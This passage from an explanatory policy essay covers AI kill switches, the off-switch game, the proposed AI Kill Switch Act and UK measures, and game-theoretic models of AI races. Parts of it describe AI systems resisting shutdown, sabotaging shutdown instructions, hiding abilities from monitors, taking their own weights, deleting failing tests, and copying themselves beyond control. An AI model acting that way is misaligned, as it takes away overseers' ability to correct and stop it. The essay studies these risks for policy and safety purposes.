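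This works like the handle a train driver has to keep holding down. It would reach copies that a factory switch can't, if they ran on chips with the feature. Chips already in use don't have it, and manufacturers in every chip-making country would need to include it. A fault or an attack at the source of the messages could also shut down every data centre that depended on them.

### Stopping a copy that could be anywhere

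Vermeer told Hall that doing any of this worldwide would be almost impossible. His earlier paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened people on a large scale. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and compared three drastic options.

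One possible kill switch is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse from a single burst would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that level would therefore take roughly 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, many computers would probably survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

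Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has no main switch. Vermeer looked at three places to attack it:

- **Routing.** Large network operators tell one another which paths data can take. If all the biggest withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States.
- **The address system.** Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could skip the names and use the numbers.
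- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these might contain the AI, but none would remove it from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that without the internet.

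The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them. The vermin should ideally have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Likewise, restrictions that keep the hunter/killer under human control could make it too weak to win. It might still have a big advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could.

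Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He assumes a severe case, an AI that can keep running without human maintainers, whereas present systems depend on people to supply electricity, replace chips and pay the bills. A less capable rogue AI might run on a few thousand stolen or rented chips, which its hosts could disconnect once they discovered it. The study therefore gives little guidance on the more likely case, in which a copy is running undetected in a handful of places.

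*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing now in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack. A kill switch would be no use once such an incident had begun, so the resilience has to be built beforehand.

### An operator who notices in time

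Before anyone uses a kill switch, someone must know that something is wrong and which system is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. An official will consider retaliation if the suspect is a foreign government, but will call the developer if it is an American company's model. Hugging Face had much the same problem in July, when it disclosed the attack on its servers before it knew the source.

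Kahana and Baker told Hall that better monitoring is important for catching incidents early. But monitoring alone doesn't determine when to act. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because everyone accepts the price index as the measure of a crash. AI companies have no comparable number for misbehaviour, so people have to decide, and Nitzberg points out that they may have to do so before they have all the facts. Kahana argues that companies should settle their responses in advance, because without the right policies "they have no prayer".

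The companies that know the most about a system may also be the most reluctant to shut it down. Vermeer says they lack the incentive to use a switch even where building one is trivial, since a shutdown costs them business and helps their competitors. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million, and the incident it fears would do $1 billion of damage, of which it would pay $100 million. Stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance of the incident passes 5%, but for the company only once it passes 50%. Between those two figures, an outside authority would want to stop a system that its owner would rather leave running. This is a good argument for giving a government the power to order a shutdown, though officials would depend on the company for most of their information.

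### A machine that doesn't mind being stopped

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so while it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no survival instinct.

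Their answer is a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U can be negative, and only the human knows its value. The robot can act immediately, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, written E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can do no better than act if the average value of U is positive and switch off if it isn't, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's gain from leaving the switch in human hands is the difference:

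gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, a gain of 4, because the human blocks the harmful cases. If the robot is certain that U is +10, both choices are worth 10 and waiting gains nothing.

If the human is rational, the robot's gain from leaving the switch working is never negative, so it has no reason to disable it. This holds only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about U. A power cut also stops the robot, but it happens regardless of U, so the robot learns nothing from it and would prefer to avoid it. Earlier work had tried to make a machine neutral about shutdown by adjusting its goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this approach at best left the machine indifferent between disabling its switch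 and switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes, and this changes the result. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red button. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for a human who decides correctly only some of the time. In the example above, with mistakes equally likely in good and bad cases, the robot should wait only if the human is right more than two-thirds of the time. The requirement rises as the robot grows more confident:

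| Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking a human who is always right | How often the human must be right for asking to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | More than 67% |
| 2% | 0.4 | More than 96% |
| 0.2% | 0.04 | More than 99.6% |
| 0% | 0 | Always |

A machine that learns more about what people want will usually become more confident, so its reason to obey the switch weakens as it improves. This is a problem if the confidence is unjustified, because the machine then overrides people in exactly the cases where they needed to stop it. Extreme uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that asks about everything isn't much use. The game also doesn't account for the human's time, and nobody could review every step taken by thousands of agents.

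Wängberg and colleagues also had technical objections to the original analysis of human error. It assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make mistakes according to one particular formula, and neither assumption is very natural. It also treated the robot and the human as partners, although they can disagree about what is good for the human. The new version uses a game that allows for this conflict, which fixes the mathematics without changing the main idea.

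*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the game more realistic by having the robot estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its switch alone, but uncertainty is not enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who can't tell two options apart when the options are too close in value. A robot with no uncertainty always does better by ignoring such a person on close decisions.

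The robot may also have other ways to learn what people want, such as reading its owner's messages. If it could get the same information that way, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem themselves.

A more basic limitation is that the game starts with a robot whose goal is to benefit the human, and getting a machine to have that goal is most of the alignment problem. A model whose goal is a high test score learns nothing useful about its score from being switched off, so the argument gives it no reason to cooperate. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have found AI systems that resist shutdown in tests. The game also assumes that the person at the switch wants the right thing, but in a cyberattack that person may be the attacker. The game is still useful as a design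 target because it shows what a developer would have to achieve before a machine had its own reason to allow shutdown, though it doesn't show that anyone has achieved this.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, regulates the company and does not address the machine's motives. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Accounts differ on whether the cost and revenue tests are alternatives. The bill's text requires a company to meet both, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful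 AI models* also reports.

These definitions leave gaps. A company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't offer it to anyone. A company that publishes its weights for download may not be offering a hosted service, and it couldn't stop the downloaded copies anyway. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model would escape the law until the year after its release, when its successor might already be on sale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could close some of these gaps because it would set the detailed rules on which companies and models the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would have 90 days to write the first rules and would update them every year.

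Companies under the law would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The bill doesn't mention stopping a model's training. The government's emergency power begins when one of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
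- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The last item is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its operator wanted working software. That gives officials wide discretion, which they would need because the bill also requires their orders to be proportionate to the incident.

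The graduated part is more modest than the sponsors' description suggests, because the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring companies to be able to take the steps listed in the text. Those steps are slowing a system, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

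After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check, visiting if necessary. The order would pause the model more than kill it, because the company would still have the weights and could start it again. Keeping the weights makes sense for investigators, but it also means a thief could still steal them. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days.

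Breaking the law would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order while challenging it in court.

Timing is a more serious weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the government could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. The agents in OpenAI's tests exchanged tens of thousands of messages in less than a week. A factory cut-off would prevent few injuries if workers had to file a report before using it.

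The bill may also not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to others. The government could reply that some of the agents ran on a model already on the market. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, also requires a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exemption extends to "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption once a system gets out of the test.

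According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to start again in the new Congress. Lieu will help set the House's agenda from January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

The sponsors also cite public support. Ted Lieu's office says an AI Policy Institute poll found that 86% of voters support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". That is the office's wording, and its announcement doesn't quote the poll question. The bill guarantees less than the phrase suggests, because the technical capability it requires may not reach copies or unreleased models. If the poll asked only whether companies should be able to turn off their own systems, it also left out the disputed parts,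 such as who gives the order and who pays for the disruption. Most people already favour careful management of AI, so a high figure was likely whatever image the question used.

### Switches that governments already have

The American government has already stopped two models without such a law. Ted Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking abilities. Export law controls which foreigners may receive a technology, so it is an odd way to decide whether a company may run its own product.

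The case supports Vermeer's view that stopping a hosted model mainly requires telling its owner to do it. The sponsors say their bill addresses this case, but Commerce acted because of what the models could do, and a dangerous ability alone is not one of the bill's four triggers. Unless the models had hidden something, caused harm or pursued a goal of their own, the emergency power would not have applied, and officials would have needed the export law again. A factory switch has the same limitation, because people use it when a machine malfunctions, and a model that helps a criminal break into a bank may be working correctly.

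The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an AI emergency (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the powers are aimed at catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a "runaway system" before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

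Unlike the American bill, which applies to the company, the British amendments apply to data centres. The British approach works better against stolen weights, since a minister could close a data centre running them without the developer's help. But it is also blunter, because a data centre may host systems for banks and hospitals as well as AI. Many of the models that British people use also run abroad, where a British minister can't order a shutdown.

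On 8 September 2026, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support a separate bill from Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Six days later, Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the government had also rejected the calls for a kill switch. Hale's title refers to superintelligences created in the United States, and the argument that a British switch couldn't protect Britain from an American system is reasonable. But it doesn't address the more ordinary worry that an AI agent in a British data centre could interfere with the electricity grid. A switch on the data centre's power supply would be well suited to that case.

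### Which threats a switch interrupts

A kill switch is most useful for a model running on its developer's own servers. For cyber misuse, suspending an individual account is probably the most valuable power in the American bill, though the least dramatic, because it ends the attacker's access without interrupting other users. Shutting down the whole model would cut off every user to stop one criminal, who could move to another company's model the same day. For biological misuse, suspending an account helps only while the attacker still needs advice.

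In a sudden loss of control, the switch works between the first sign of trouble and the moment the model copies itself elsewhere. Developers can lengthen that period by improving monitoring, so that they detect trouble sooner, and by tightly securing the weights, which delays the copy. They should also put the switch where the model can't reach it, either in hardware or in a separate system run by people who don't depend on the model's reports. Otherwise a capable model could disable the switch before anyone knew they needed it.

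Once a model's weights are out, one company can't shut down every copy with its own switch. Cloud providers and governments would have to find each copy and persuade or force its host to disconnect it. That may be possible for a model so large that it needs a data centre full of advanced chips, because such buildings are few and use a lot of electricity. It is much harder for a smaller model that runs on equipment a hobbyist could own. Keep-alive signals would help with copies of the large model, if chipmakers built in support for them years beforehand.

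Competition between developers needs a different safeguard, since stopping one company's model leaves its rivals free to continue and may reward them for being less careful. Slow harms are even harder to address with a kill switch. Gradual disempowerment involves no single system to stop and no particular day on which to stop it. When many agents cause small failures across an economy, an official could in principle turn off any of them, but each year more of the work depends on them and fewer employees remember how to do it by hand. The bill's provision for moving work to a backup could help, but only if a backup exists. A hospital could maintain one by keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI and having them do so for a day every few months.

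## The race and what it asks governments to do

A kill switch can't deal with competition between AI developers, which people usually call a race. The word "race" covers at least five different contests, and a policy that makes sense in one can be useless or harmful in another.

### Five kinds of race

The simplest version of the race metaphor is a sprint to a finish line, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The winner gains a lead big enough to dominate every other country, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a decisive strategic advantage. Coming second is then worth almost nothing. On this view, a government should go as fast as it can, keep its discoveries secret and hold its rivals back, for example with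 export controls that deny them advanced chips. It might also set up a state crash programme.

In an arms race, each side builds because the other does. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) traces the idea to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its rivals competed to build powerful warships. An arms race has no finish line. Winning means staying ahead or at least not falling behind, so a government will try to match whatever its rival builds. But if both sides end up poorer and no safer, they have a reason to negotiate limits.

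Companies race for revenue and market share, and a lead may last only until a competitor's next release. The government's usual job is to keep this race going by enforcing competition law. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people mistake this contest for one between countries. The leading American and Chinese companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for customers, but a country can benefit from a technology that someone else invented, as most countries did with electricity. The essay argues that the arms race metaphor harms countries other than the United States and China by making AI policy a matter of choosing a side. They would do better to find the weak points in their supply chains and use public purchasing to support domestic companies.

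In a race to the bottom, one competitor gains an edge by cutting safety work, and the others follow. They may all end up with more risk and the same market share as before. The remedy is mutual restraint, or a minimum standard that applies to everyone. Governments can also race to the bottom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they all profess support for "responsible AI" but put off concrete rules for fear of losing the lead.

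Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A company wins this race by setting a standard that others copy, which implies a policy of openness so that recruits, customers and voters can compare companies. Amodei's evidence is anecdotal, and the method can work only for practices that outsiders can see. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

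Amodei's programme draws on more than one of these races, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the export controls.

### How competition wears away safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to the bottom. In it, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

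A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, the best team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it at most a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If the second team stays behind, its rival has a 40% chance of success, which the second team values at 0.5. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.2 and overtaking is worth at most 0.2, so the second team has no reason to cut further. If the lead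 were only 0.02, the best team would lower its safety to 0.04, and the chance of disaster would be 96%.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. This table applies the formulas to the case μ = 2, where differences in capability matter fairly strongly:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
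|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, for two reasons. A team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless. The top two teams are also usually closer together when there are more teams. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams are reckless and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

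*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those could afford to compete for the lead, so the number of serious contenders is probably much closer to five.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it can reveal a close race. This finding comes from a model in which the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, limits the finding by also covering races in which a small lead only slightly improves the odds of winning. In those races, public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone safer than private knowledge, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

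The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but in practice some safety work also makes a better product. The model's teams choose once and cannot watch one another, change their minds or negotiate. The model can therefore be used to explain why racing is dangerous, but not to determine whether the racers could agree to stop.

### Whether the racers can agree

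That depends on which game they are playing. In the table, each number is what an outcome is worth to one of two players.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.6 |

The first row shows how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing. Racing earns a player 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each player gains a point by breaking them. An agreement needs a penalty larger than that gain and a way to detect cheating.

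A stag hunt takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing only 2, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. But each side may doubt that the other will hold back, and if the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half, so reassuring each side that the other will hold back can be enough to prevent a race.

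Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the real situation is much closer to a stag hunt. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including a war to stop the leader. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Racing alone is then exactly as good as mutual restraint, so racing is still the better choice for a side with the slightest doubt about its rival. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but this order isn't quite that of a stag hunt, in which racing alone would have to be somewhat worse than mutual restraint.

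*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' assumption that superintelligence could defeat any army, but argues that this is a reason not to race. A system that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it, and rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. On this argument, the case against racing to build superintelligence grows stronger as its expected military advantage increases, even for a country with no competitors.

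*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country maximises its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses always loses by that measure. But the measure leaves out disaster, so the model can't show that countries would race despite the risk of disaster.

In a deadlock, both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither wants an agreement. The numbers in the table come from a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never choose it can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is their accumulated risk of ruin. Both therefore do better by never choosing safety unless p exceeds about 13%. An official who puts the risk at 5% would disagree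 with one who puts it at 20% about whether an agreement is worth negotiating.

These games treat the players as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country is ahead, and assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize for winning, both pause. If they consider it much less bad, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, the result can be a stag hunt or what the researchers call "subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. This last outcome is the one American opponents of a pause fear. The 15% is a rough estimate from expert surveys, and what the countries do depends on how bad their leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues point to growing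 alarm among researchers and the public, which is only indirect evidence of what leaders believe.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but thought a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position, each of which decides when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

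Faster news doesn't always help. When companies only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the companies can also slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading model gets ahead of it. Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as AI can. If the companies kept AI level with safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Together, they would do better this way than by racing only if racing carried a disaster risk above roughly 10% a year. That threshold is high because in this model the companies lose only their future profits in a disaster. Everyone else would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

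The companies race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing becomes harder if companies can hide their most advanced models until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals was dangerous. But Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see whether their rivals have stopped. A good arrangement would therefore have outside evaluators confirm that a company has paused without revealing how capable its unreleased model is. That would be difficult, since the records that prove a pause may also show how far the company had got.

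### Whether "race" is the right word

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, argues that military competition over AI isn't an arms race by the usual definition. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile or a tank. Scharre still thinks the competition is risky, because countries that believe they are in a race may cut back on testing and deploy unsafe systems. So even if the metaphor is wrong about the technology, it could still cause the harm people associate with arms races.

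*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by two law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), mainly disputes that the competition has a finish line. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but no AI model ends the competition unless its owner uses it to permanently cripple the other side. The paper also argues that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. The release still showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Rivals also train their models on a leader's answers. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

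The evidence for leaks is strong, but it doesn't clearly favour slowing down, because a government that learns its lead is leaking may well respond with more secrecy. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads have lasted for decades. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy, which is an argument for export controls on chips. In May they doubted that self-improving AI would give anyone a lasting lead, partly because they expected diminishing returns. The acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic weakens that reason, though a leader's advances can still leak even if it moves faster.

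Their most worrying argument is that the metaphor may be self-fulfilling. One country invests because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees a threat and invests too, and each can then cite the other's investment as proof of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a small example. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

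Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes the race as partly a product of lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, partly to argue for relaxing copyright rules.

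A company can profit from a claim that is true. It is more telling that people use the same race to defend opposite policies, depending on what they count as winning. Anthropic and the Biden administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it wouldn't reach AGI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that America wins when the rest of the world uses its technology, so it should sell more chips.

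CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019, to measure how often they described AI as a competition. The number of articles that did so rose over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the idea to explain events, while a smaller but growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. In the United States, the people who used it to call for change were most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits Transformer's account. The study covers nothing after 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how common the metaphor is now.

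### The case for calling it a race

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This argument doesn't require a finish line, although the plan also compares the contest to the space race. The industrial revolution gives the argument some support, because countries that were slow to adopt steam power and modern industry suffered badly even though that contest had no finish line. Scharre reports that between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7% in Russia. By 1914, he adds, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

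There is also good evidence that China wants to compete. Its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executive of Alibaba has presented a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Lewis, who dislikes the arms race metaphor, still thinks China believes it must overtake the United States and that neither government is willing to compromise.

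It is less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Official plans can leave out what a government does in secret, but building the largest models takes enormous data centres, and Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power.

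If the contest is about adoption, as the industrial comparison suggests, a government should help hospitals and factories use AI well. Safety tests on a handful of the most advanced models would hardly slow adoption. The race metaphor changes policy most when officials picture a sprint. Vice President Vance has worried that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. His claim compares two risks that somebody would have to estimate, but the image of a sprint makes it sound obvious. He may be right about some systems, such as defences against drones.

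### The missile gap

The United States has raced before to catch a rival that was actually behind. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, intelligence agencies concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Analysts in the Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined them, and the true figures stayed secret for years.

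The article argues that the sprint brought forward a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The mistaken belief probably affected the timing and size of the American arsenal more than its existence, since both countries wanted long-range missiles anyway. Correcting it didn't end the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had contractors, military plans and political promises behind it, so better information came too late to make much difference.

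In some ways, it would be easier to misjudge a rival's AI than its missiles. Officials could count missiles once they had good photographs, but Lewis notes that national strength in AI can be measured in many ways, with little agreement about which ones matter. A country can also exaggerate what its software does. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American researchers can download and test them. This makes it hard to invent a gap between released models, so the danger lies in rumours about secret ones.

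According to Transformer, one such rumour came from Sam Altman, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### Proposals for a new Manhattan Project

The idea has since become an official recommendation. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Public enthusiasm for such a project is doubtful, since mentioning the original did not increase support for military AI spending in Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment.

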